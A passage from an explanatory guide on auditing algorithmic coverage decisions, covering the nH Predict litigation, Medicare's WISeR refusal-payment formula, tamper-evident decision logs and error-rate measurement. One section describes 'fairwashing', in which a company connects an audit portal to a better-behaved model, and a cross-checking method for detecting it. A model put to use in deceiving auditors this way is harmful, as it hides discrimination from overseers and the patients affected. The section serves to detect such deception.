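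The software nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test against its training target alone. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers pointed to barriers to getting care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own national data for almost 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new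 target that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84 per cent.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts only conditions that doctors have diagnosed, and the sickest patients are not always the ones a care programme can help most. Measuring illness instead of cost therefore fit the programme's purpose better, but not exactly. The auditor has to defend the replacement measure as well as criticise the original.

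Using predicted cost would also harm different people at the fictional insurer than it did at the hospital. The hospital gave extra help to patients with high predicted costs, so patients whose costs were low for how ill they were missed out. The insurer refuses stays with high predicted costs, so the people most at risk are those whose recovery is unusually expensive. An auditor who copied the hospital study and looked only for patients with unusually low costs would miss them.

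Later work found the same problem outside software. In *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties*, Kakani, Chandra, Mullainathan and colleagues (2020) examined American relief money that the government distributed according to hospitals' past revenue. Among counties that received similar amounts, those with large Black populations had a heavier burden of COVID-19. In their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan, Stern and colleagues (2021) set out a procedure for detecting the problem. An organisation writes down what each algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts, then checks whether people with equal scores are also equal on the ideal measure.

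### The records behind UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Obermeyer's team had the hospital's data, but an outsider who suspects that a company's real objective differs from its stated one may have to get the evidence through a court, as the plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* are trying to do. The plaintiffs are patients who had private Medicare plans from UnitedHealth, or the estates of such patients. They allege that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for care, mostly in nursing homes. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier patients in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

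In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed the contract claims to continue. The plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did, which makes the case close to an audit against a stated objective.

The plaintiffs asked for seven categories of records. The *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (9 March 2026) granted one in full and the other six in part.

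| Records requested | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for care after a hospital stay | Nursing-home policies and staff training since January 2017, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Analyses of compliance with general medical standards, and policies for facilities that do not use nH Predict |
| Development and use of nH Predict | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether its purpose was to supplant doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the underlying medical guidelines |
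| Acquisition and finances | Records on buying naviHealth to handle claims for this care, and any projected savings on those claims | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Appraisal, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
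| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing refused |
| People involved | Staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of thousands of other staff |

UnitedHealth wanted to exclude anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The court disagreed because a change in policies, incentives or refusals at that point could be circumstantial evidence. It cited a Senate report that the company's refusal rate for such care had more than doubled. An auditor should also ask for records from before a company adopted a system. Without them, nobody can tell whether strict decisions began with the software or predated it.

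The split in the financial records is also sensible. The company argued that ordinary profit-seeking is not evidence of bad faith, and overall revenue would do little to explain why a particular patient lost her coverage. A forecast of savings on nursing-home claims is more specific. If the buyer had budgeted for shorter stays before anyone had reviewed the patients, an auditor would want to know which patients the company expected to leave early, and on what medical grounds.

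The court was not persuaded that the source code was relevant to the contract claims, and the code would probably add little on whether doctors made the decisions. But the refused data could be very useful to an auditor checking whether the predictions reflect medical need. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, quote Obermeyer's objection that "length of stay is not some biological variable". Some earlier patients left because they could not pay or had poor insurance. A model trained on their stays predicts how long similar patients stayed, which may be shorter than they needed.

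Ross and Herman also obtained documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth measured its case managers against a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict had projected. In 2023 the company tightened the target to less than 1 per cent. It applied the target to the combined stays of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with a total of 100 predicted days could stay no more than 101. A form in the documents listed the target under the heading of ensuring "appropriate utilization".

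If a case manager had 27 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, the predicted total would be 459 days, and the actual total could exceed it by only four. One patient who caught pneumonia could use up those four days, unless others left early. The 2023 calculation also counted short stays, including those that ended because the patient returned to hospital, so a patient whose condition worsened could help a case manager meet the target.

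The target also makes the model's accuracy hard to judge. If staff try to end stays on the predicted date, actual stays will closely match the predictions, so the model will look accurate to an auditor who compares the two, even if it estimates need poorly. The comparison would be more informative for patients whose plans did not use nH Predict to manage their care.

Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals that included it, though she had also missed paperwork deadlines. NaviHealth's spokesperson said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how strictly managers enforced it comes mainly from a few former employees. The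 disciplinary records that the court ordered the company to produce should help settle that.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a planning tool that helps families and staff prepare for a patient's discharge. According to its filing, care coordinators can approve care, but only physicians can refuse it, and they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the program. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

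The filing also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. If those reviews take place around the predicted discharge date, refusals would cluster there even if doctors ignored the prediction, so clustering alone wouldn't prove that doctors follow the program. A better test would compare similar patients who were reviewed on the same day of their stay but had different predictions. If the doctors ignore nH Predict, the predictions should make little difference to who loses coverage.

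No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the March order concerned only which records were relevant. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the defendants to amend their answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Medicare's payment formula for refusals

The US government has published a rewarded objective as a formula. Since January 2026, a Medicare pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has paid technology companies to review certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) that the pilot aims to reduce clinically unsupported care while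 preserving access to appropriate services. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria.

Doctors can ask for approval before treatment. If they treat a patient without asking, a company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. For each request it refuses in advance, the company can earn

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 25 per cent × *q*

The benchmark *B* is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's contractors in that state rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts it because those savings predate the pilot. The quality multiplier *q* is 100, 95 or 90 per cent, depending on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and speed. For a claim reviewed after treatment, the spending averted by the refusal replaces *B* in the calculation.

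Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10 per cent. A company with the top quality score earns $4,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $900 for a refusal, and one with the lowest score earns $810. An approval earns nothing. If the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, the company loses the payment. CMS also takes the payment back if Medicare pays for the treatment after a successful appeal.

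Suppose the company refuses a patient who qualifies. If 40 per cent of such refusals are reversed, the company earns an average of $540 per refusal. A reversal takes away the payment but adds no fine, so the company receives only what it would have received for approving her at the start, though it must pay to review resubmissions. If every refused doctor resubmitted once and each review cost $60, wrongful refusals would still be profitable unless more than 93 per cent of them were reversed.

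The quality score is a weak deterrent by itself. A company with 1,000 paid refusals and the top score would earn $900,000. If it refused more freely and fell to the lowest score, it would earn more than that with only 1,112 paid refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, makes a similar criticism of the small reductions (EFF, 2026). But CMS has stronger powers. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists withheld payments and removal from the pilot among the possible penalties for poor performance, and a company that expected to lose its contract would have good reason to be careful.

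Resubmissions and appeals reveal a wrongful refusal only if somebody contests it. To appeal, a doctor must first provide the treatment without approval and submit a claim that Medicare will deny. Many doctors may be unwilling to take that risk with an expensive procedure. The company keeps its $900 if the doctor gives up and the patient goes untreated.

The company can also keep its payment for a refusal when the treatment is only delayed. A request made more than 120 days after the original refusal counts as new. If the company then approves it, the guide has no rule for taking back the payment for the earlier refusal, even though Medicare now pays for the treatment as well. The formula doesn't deduct the cost of any other care the patient needed in the meantime, either.

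Two safeguards apply even when nobody contests a refusal. A clinician must confirm each refusal, and CMS says it will regularly audit whether decisions match the coverage criteria. Those audits could find errors that appeals miss if they include enough uncontested refusals and the auditors decide the cases afresh. The clinician's check is less independent because the clinician works for the company that earns the payment.

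Early figures from the pilot do not show how many refusals were wrong. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a report that about 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest. This suggests that physicians there were not simply confirming the first result, but it does not show whether the remaining 16 per cent should have been approved.

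The pilot is small for now, but CMS may add treatments and states later. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) that about 207,500 people in the six pilot states had one of the selected treatments in 2024. KFF expects only a modest effect in the first year.

Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that within three months of the pilot's start, CMS had sent letters to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusal. In May, GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the pilot to Congress. That decision allowed an attempt at repeal, which the Senate defeated in a party-line vote in July (Olsen,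 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running in early November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

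## Getting access and reconstructing decisions from logs

To apply the insurer's pass marks, the auditor needs to know what happened in individual cases. How much the auditor can learn depends on what the insurer recorded at the time and what it will let the auditor see. The auditor should first ask the insurer to stop deleting logs, old model versions and emails, because routine deletion will otherwise continue while they negotiate access.

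### What each kind of access can answer

A journalist may have only refusal letters and published figures, while an auditor working for the board can usually get logs, code and interviews as well.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What the auditor still cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs, such as letters and annual figures | How many people the insurer refused and what it told them | What information the model had about them |
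| Queries, meaning test cases that the auditor submits | How the decision changes when one detail of a case changes | How the insurer treated real patients, and whether they faced the same version |
| Logs | What the system and the staff did in each real case | Anything that nobody recorded, and whether the recorded data were true |
| Model and code | What the developers trained the model to predict, and any coding mistakes | How staff used the results |
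| Staff interviews | Who chose the cut-off, what managers reward, and which unofficial shortcuts people use | How often any of this happened |

None of these shows whether a particular stay met the coverage criteria, so the auditor also needs patients' medical files for the blind re-review.

An auditor would usually learn more from the logs than from the code. The design documents already show that the model predicts cost, but only the logs connect the model to the 12,000 people it refused. The code matters more when the fault is a programming mistake, as in Arkansas.

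*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) summarises a common classification of access to a model. An auditor with black-box access can submit cases and see the outputs. Grey-box access lets the auditor inspect part of the model, and white-box access all of it, including its internal settings. Outside-the-box access covers documents such as descriptions of the developers' methods and internal test results.

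Poor data can undermine an audit even when the auditor has the right kind of access. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other predicting health coverage. The simulated auditor received either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Although comparing a model's results between groups is one of the simplest audit tasks, removing or anonymising data to protect privacy could greatly increase the errors in audits that used individual records.

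Removing details to protect patients would probably harm blind re-review more than a comparison between groups, because re-review needs more detail. Without dates, hospital names and doctors' notes, the auditor could not match a record with a letter, and a doctor could not judge whether the stay qualified. The insurer could protect patients with less damage to the audit by letting the auditor read complete records in a secure room. Zaccour and colleagues also warn that an organisation can release poor data, claim credit for cooperating, and keep the model's disparities hidden. The auditor should choose the sample of cases, because the insurer could leave out the worst ones.

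### What a usable log contains

A decision log records, at the time of each decision, the inputs, the version of the system, the output and what people then did. The table shows an invented entry for the stroke patient whose stay the insurer refused.

| Field | Entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Request 48213, received 3 March 2026 at 09:12 | Matching the case to letters and payments |
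| Inputs as seen | Age 71; stroke; 24 days requested; therapist's assessment missing, so the software used the average score | Replaying the case and finding data errors |
| Model and prompt version | Cost model 4.2; no prompt | Finding the right version to replay |
| Threshold | Refuse if the score is above 0.75 | Detecting changes to the cut-off |
| Output and score | Predicted cost $31,400; score 0.81; refuse | Seeing how close the case was |
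| Alternatives considered | A 14-day stay, score 0.69, not offered | Checking whether a different request would have passed |
| Human reviewer | Nurse 114 | Comparing reviewers |
| Time spent | 1 minute 50 seconds; medical file not opened | Checking that a real review took place |
| Override | None | Measuring how often staff disagree |
| Reason sent | "Your stay does not meet our coverage criteria" | Comparing the letter with what happened |
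| Later appeal | Filed 20 March; refusal reversed 8 April | Finding possible errors |

An auditor can find several problems in this entry without analyzing the model. The nurse confirmed the refusal without opening the medical file, although the letter stated that a nurse had reviewed it. The letter gave no criterion that the patient could dispute. The system would have accepted a shorter stay for the same patient in the same condition, which is a reason to test whether cost determined the refusal.

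The entry does not prove that she met the criteria. The reversal on appeal suggests that she did, but the appeal reviewers may have had documents that the insurer lacked in March.

The log has to contain the inputs exactly as they reached the model. Here the therapist's assessment was missing and the software filled the gap with an average, so the model scored the patient as if her difficulties were average. If the log only linked to the hospital's current file, the assessment might have been added since, and nobody would see that the model had scored her without it. The log also needs a separate field for the threshold, because staff can often change it without changing the model. For a system that uses a language model, the log should include the full prompt and any written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

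Many logs contain little more than a request and a verdict. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) measured how much such logs leave out. Chernov's prototype helps software agents choose among the tools and services that could complete a task, and it saves a full record of each decision, including the options it rejected and the reasons. Chernov compared these records with admission logs, which ordinary software keeps when it checks a single proposed action against a set of rules.

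Chernov tried to answer six audit questions from each record alone. The full record was enough for all six. The admission log was enough for two: whether the software had accepted the request, and the reason for any rejection. It did not show which option had handled the request, what else the software had considered, or whether an acceptable alternative existed, and it did not contain enough information to reproduce the decision.

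The comparison favours the full record partly by design. Chernov built the prototype, chose the questions and tested them on the prototype's decisions. Admission software never receives alternatives, so its log could not be used to answer questions about them. The prototype's records were also incomplete by Chernov's own definition of a full record. They contained three of the seven required items, parts of three more, and nothing about the circumstances at the time, but they were enough to answer every question.

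To test reproducibility, Chernov checked whether the system had chosen the option that, according to the record, ranked highest among those that passed the rules. It had in all ten decisions. The records were therefore consistent, but the test could not have caught a mistake in the ranking itself. The insurer's log could pass a similar test even if every cost prediction were wrong.

### Checking the log

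An auditor should test a log before relying on it, starting with whether any cases are missing. Careful analysis of a sample has limited value if the worst refusals were never logged.

The auditor first compares the log with records that other departments or organisations keep. Suppose the insurer's log contains 12,000 refusals, but the contractor that posts its letters billed it for 12,300 refusal letters. Of the extra letters, 180 were duplicates. The other 120 went to patients whose requests a manager had refused outside the system. Nobody logged those refusals, so a sample from the log would miss them.

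The auditor can also compare logged decisions with payments. An approved stay should normally lead to a payment, unless the patient died or went elsewhere. A payment for a refused stay suggests an appeal or an unrecorded change of mind. The auditor needs to match individual cases because totals can agree by accident, as when 50 letters have no logged refusal and 50 logged refusals have no letter. Hospitals' own lists of requests are particularly useful because the insurer does not control them and they include any requests it failed to log.

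The next check is to replay logged cases through the version of the system that decided them. This requires the saved inputs, the model, the cut-off and the software that prepared the data. The auditor should run the replay or watch it. Different computers can produce slightly different scores, so the auditor decides beforehand how large a difference to accept. The auditor also includes extra cases near the cut-off, where a tiny difference can change the decision.

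If the auditor replays 300 randomly chosen cases and they all give the logged result, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the cases in the log would give a different one. If 1 per cent would, the chance of 300 matches in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. When some cases don't match, their dates may explain why. If 11 out of 12 mismatches come from the same week in June, somebody probably changed the cut-off that week without recording it. Even if every case matches, the refusals could still be wrong, because a replay only tests whether the log describes the system accurately.

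The auditor then looks for missing overrides. If the log shows that nurses confirmed every recommended refusal, they may have always agreed with the model or been afraid to disagree. The software may also overwrite the original recommendation with the final decision, which would erase any disagreement. Payments for stays recorded as refused, with no appeal on file, probably reflect overrides that nobody logged.

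Nurses may also avoid the override button by editing the request. If a request for 24 days becomes 20, then 16, then 14 within ten minutes, a nurse has probably learned what the model will accept. An auditor who counted only overrides would miss this. Interviews with nurses can help explain the edits, especially if they know what happened to colleagues who often overrode the model.

Finally, the auditor measures how long the reviews took. If payroll records show that nurses spent 600 hours on the 12,000 refusals, they averaged three minutes per refusal. But a nurse who spends 10 seconds on each of 90 cases and half an hour on each of 10 others also averages about three minutes, although she has properly reviewed only a tenth of them. The auditor should therefore check the time spent on each case and how many refusals a nurse confirmed within the same minute.

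The auditor can judge these times by measuring how long nurses from outside the insurer take to review some of the same files. If they typically need 15 minutes, a nurse who confirmed a refusal after 20 seconds cannot have reviewed it properly, unless she read the file in another program. The medical record system's access log can show whether she opened it. Recorded times can also be too long, because a nurse may leave a case open during lunch. A rushed review breaks the promise in the refusal letter, but the refusal may still have been correct.

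### Detecting altered records

An insurer that expected an audit could rewrite its log, for example by adding "medical file opened" to refusals that nurses had confirmed without reading. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, commonly SHA-256, which turns a record of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the record produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same fingerprint.

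In a hash chain, the software calculates each new fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint. If *r* is a record, *h* a fingerprint and *H* the hash function, then

*h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*r*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = *H*(*r*₃, *h*₂), and so on.

If somebody alters record 5,000, its fingerprint and every later one will change. The insurer could still recalculate the whole chain so that it looked intact. To prevent that, it has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator, every day. If it later rewrites an old record, its chain will no longer match the fingerprints the outsider holds.

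Checking a chain can mean recalculating thousands of fingerprints. A Merkle tree makes it faster to check one record. Suppose there are four records, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each record, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, and does the same for C and D. It then hashes the two results into a single fingerprint called the root, which the insurer sends to the outsider.

To prove that C is in the tree, the insurer gives the auditor record C, the fingerprint of D, and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the outsider's copy. In a tree of 100,000 records, each proof needs only 17 fingerprints besides the record, and the auditor does not need to see any other patient's data.

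*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) combines both structures in a prototype for credit decisions. The prototype signs a packet of evidence for each decision, puts the packets' fingerprints into Merkle trees and chains the roots together. It joins up to 32 fingerprints at a time instead of two, so a tree of 10,000 records has only three levels. The paper reports that a proof takes three hashes, but three is the number of levels, and each level can require up to 31 fingerprints. The prototype produced about 4,100 packets a second. At that speed, it could process a year of the insurer's requests in under half a minute, so computing time is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

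Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the organisation creating the packets is honest. Tamper evidence can show that a record has not changed since the insurer sent its fingerprint to an outsider, but not that the record was ever true. If the software logs a completed review whenever a nurse clicks "confirm", the chain will preserve thousands of reviews that never took place. The chain will also show no gap where the manager refused 120 patients by hand. If the insurer builds the chain only a week before the audit, the chain gives no protection against earlier changes.

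### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

An auditor's test cases usually go through a portal that the organisation controls. The organisation could connect that portal to a better-behaved model than the one its customers face. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues study this practice, known as fairwashing, when a company uses it to hide discrimination. They prove that, under their assumptions, an auditor who relies on the portal alone cannot detect it. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company knows what the auditor is measuring and can return answers that pass.

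Researchers found differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Such differences show that an official interface can be unreliable, but they could come from technical faults and do not prove intent to deceive.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a two-source audit, which compares the portal's answers with evidence the company cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the results ordinary users get. The two sources will rarely agree completely, even if the company is honest. For example, a hiring company's portal might have a field for gender while its public application form has only a name, so the auditor must guess the gender and will sometimes be wrong. The auditor estimates how many mismatches such errors would cause and suspects manipulation only if there are clearly more than that.

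The method was tested in simulated audits of a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model gave women favourable predictions at 24 per cent of the rate for men, below the 80 per cent needed to pass. The simulated company passed by changing 32 per cent of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones on the audit portal. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, guessing gender from first names with 94.2 per cent accuracy. The reported chance of detecting the manipulation was 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest company.

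These figures don't quite fit together. Wrong guesses about gender should cause about 7 mismatches in 127 cross-checks, and the auditor would tolerate up to about 12. With *g* as the share of answers the company changed and *p* as the accuracy of the guesses, the paper's formula for the share of mismatches is

*g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *p*) = 0.32 × 0.942 + 0.68 × 0.058 ≈ 0.34.

That would be about 43 mismatches, which the auditor would almost certainly notice. The reported 70 per cent may be lower because the company changed answers only for some women, while the formula applies the 32 per cent to every cross-check. Either way, an auditor should calculate a sample size for the system being audited instead of copying the figure of 127.

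The company must not supply the estimate of honest mismatches, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that it could claim a high rate and hide its manipulation within that rate. At the insurer, the auditor could submit hospitals' copies of past requests to the test portal and compare the results with the letters patients received. If the insurer blamed the differences on data entry, the auditor could have outsiders enter a sample of the same requests and count the mistakes they made.

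### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but these rules do not yet apply. The logs will have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act as lawmakers amended it in July.

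The act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Those logs must record the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the act does not specify whether the log must include the cut-off, the time a reviewer spent, or the reason sent to the person affected. A company could probably comply with a log that has too little information for the checks described above.

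The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market.

If an insurer kept logs for only six months, half the year's logs would be gone by the time of an annual audit. Lawsuits can involve much older decisions, as the UnitedHealth case does.

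The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

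Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore avoid the logging rules for years by continuing to use an old model, which may well be the one with the worst records.

The fictional insurer might fall outside the rules even if it operated in Europe. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), but refusing a rehabilitation stay is arguably neither. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still out for consultation in mid-2026.

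The Digital Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them and retain relevant data. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They will not cover most insurers, so an auditor should secure access and data retention by contract.

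### Working without logs

If the insurer kept no logs, the auditor can still reconstruct part of what happened. Hospitals have copies of their requests, the insurer or its contractor may have copies of the decision letters, and the finance department has the payment records. The auditor can match these documents to establish what each hospital asked for and what the insurer decided. But the data that reached the model may have differed from the request, because clerks can mistype a diagnosis and software can fill in missing values.

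Letters that patients or their lawyers provide are good evidence about the individual cases, but an auditor who treated them as a random sample would overestimate the error rate. People who seek help are more likely to have strong grounds for complaint.

Old versions of the model may still be in software archives or backups, even if nobody recorded when the insurer used each one. The auditor can run the hospitals' requests through every version and compare the results with the letters. Suppose version 4.1 reproduces 96 per cent of decisions up to the end of May, version 4.2 reproduces 95 per cent from June onwards, and each does much worse in the other period. Then the insurer probably switched versions around 1 June, and the vendor's invoices or release notes may confirm the date. The remaining mismatches could come from overrides, data-entry errors or unrecorded changes, and the auditor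 may be unable to tell which.

If no copy of the model survives, the auditor can train a substitute on the hospitals' requests and the insurer's decisions. Zaccour and colleagues mention this among the workarounds proposed for auditors with little access. The substitute may predict the insurer's decisions well but rely on different information. For example, it might use the length of the requested stay where the lost model used the patient's past bills. The substitute is therefore weak evidence of why the insurer refused any request.

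Some information is probably permanently lost, including the original scores and any doubts the nurses never wrote down. Payroll and login records may give an upper limit on how long the nurses spent reviewing cases. A blind re-review of the old cases is also possible if the medical files survive.

Three months after starting proper logging, the insurer would have complete records of about 3,000 refusals. These would be a reasonable guide to earlier refusals if the model, the cut-off and the mix of patients had stayed much the same. The auditor should check that against the software archive and the hospitals' requests rather than rely on the insurer's word.

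## Measuring how often the decisions are wrong

An auditor can estimate how many of the 12,000 logged refusals were wrong, with a known margin of error, by arranging a blind re-review of a random sample.

### Two kinds of error

Overall accuracy does not help in choosing between systems that make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the insurer is choosing between a lenient cut-off and a strict one for its 100,000 requests, of which 10,000 fail the criteria.

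| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Stays refused | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful approvals | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 94 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 17 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Share of qualifying patients refused | 1.1 per cent | 5.6 per cent |

Both cut-offs give the right answer in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for software that approved everything. But the strict cut-off turns away five times as many qualifying patients as the other. The last two rows give the same wrongful refusals as percentages of different totals, and an insurer that wanted to look good would publish only the smaller percentage. A patient who has been refused needs to know the share of refusals that were wrong, while somebody choosing an insurer needs to know the share of qualifying patients it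 refuses.

Separate counts also let the auditor weigh the errors by the harm they do:

total harm = (harm per wrongful refusal × wrongful refusals) + (harm per wrongful approval × wrongful approvals)

A wrongful approval wastes $20,000, which the insurer's customers share through slightly higher premiums, while a wrongful refusal may leave one patient permanently unable to walk properly. In this example, the strict cut-off does less harm only if a wrongful refusal is less serious than wasting $20,000. When the board sets the pass marks, it should decide openly how much weight to give each kind of error.

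The US government counts the two kinds of error separately in its food aid programme. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts the national error rate for refused or ended benefits at 43.81 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year. State rates ranged from 7 per cent in South Dakota to 82 per cent in Georgia. The rate includes procedural faults such as unclear notices, so it overstates how many people wrongly lost food aid. New Mexico's rate was 54 per cent. Kozlowski's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) gives the state's target for the following year as 1 per cent.

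The financial penalties, however, depend on errors in payments to people who do receive food aid. According to the US Department of Agriculture, states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. A state would not reduce that bill by correcting wrongful refusals, and might even reduce it by refusing complicated cases.

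### What nobody sees after a refusal

Statisticians call the missing outcomes of refused patients the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that is being evaluated or improved.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients treated after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could interpret the outcomes of 1,429 of them, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Prediction models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different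 estimates for the others, so a test on known outcomes alone could have missed the difference. The experts' estimates are informed guesses, and Shen and colleagues do not treat them as the truth.

The insurer's stated objective is to approve stays that meet the coverage criteria. This makes its auditor's task easier in one respect, because a doctor can usually judge whether a stay meets them from the file as it stood on the day of the request. Some criteria require a forecast, such as whether the patient is likely to benefit from daily therapy. To check those forecasts, the insurer could approve 200 randomly chosen stays that it would otherwise refuse and follow the patients' recovery, at a cost of about $4 million.

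Appeals, like the letters that lawyers collect, are not a random sample of decisions, even if checking them seems cheaper. Patients are more likely to appeal if they have a persistent relative or a hospital willing to do the paperwork. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) interviews Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, who says that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal.

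*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists several statistical methods to correct for this kind of gap. One gives extra weight to the kinds of case that rarely appear in the data. If one in three refused patients with family nearby appeals, but only one in twenty of those living alone does, then an appeal counts three times if the patient has family nearby and twenty times if the patient lives alone.

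The correction works only if, among patients who look alike in the records, those who appeal are no more likely to qualify than those who don't. That is probably false at the insurer, because a hospital doctor who has met the patient knows things that never reach the database and will encourage the appeals that look winnable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a similar problem, where a decision-maker such as a judge knows more than the records contain. Without stronger assumptions, the data may support only a range of answers.

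### What American appeals show

The US Department of Health and Human Services inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers requests that 19 private Medicare insurers received in June 2024 for nursing-facility stays after hospital care. The insurers refused 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed refusals. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict, processed half of all the requests. It refused 14 per cent, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its appealed refusals.

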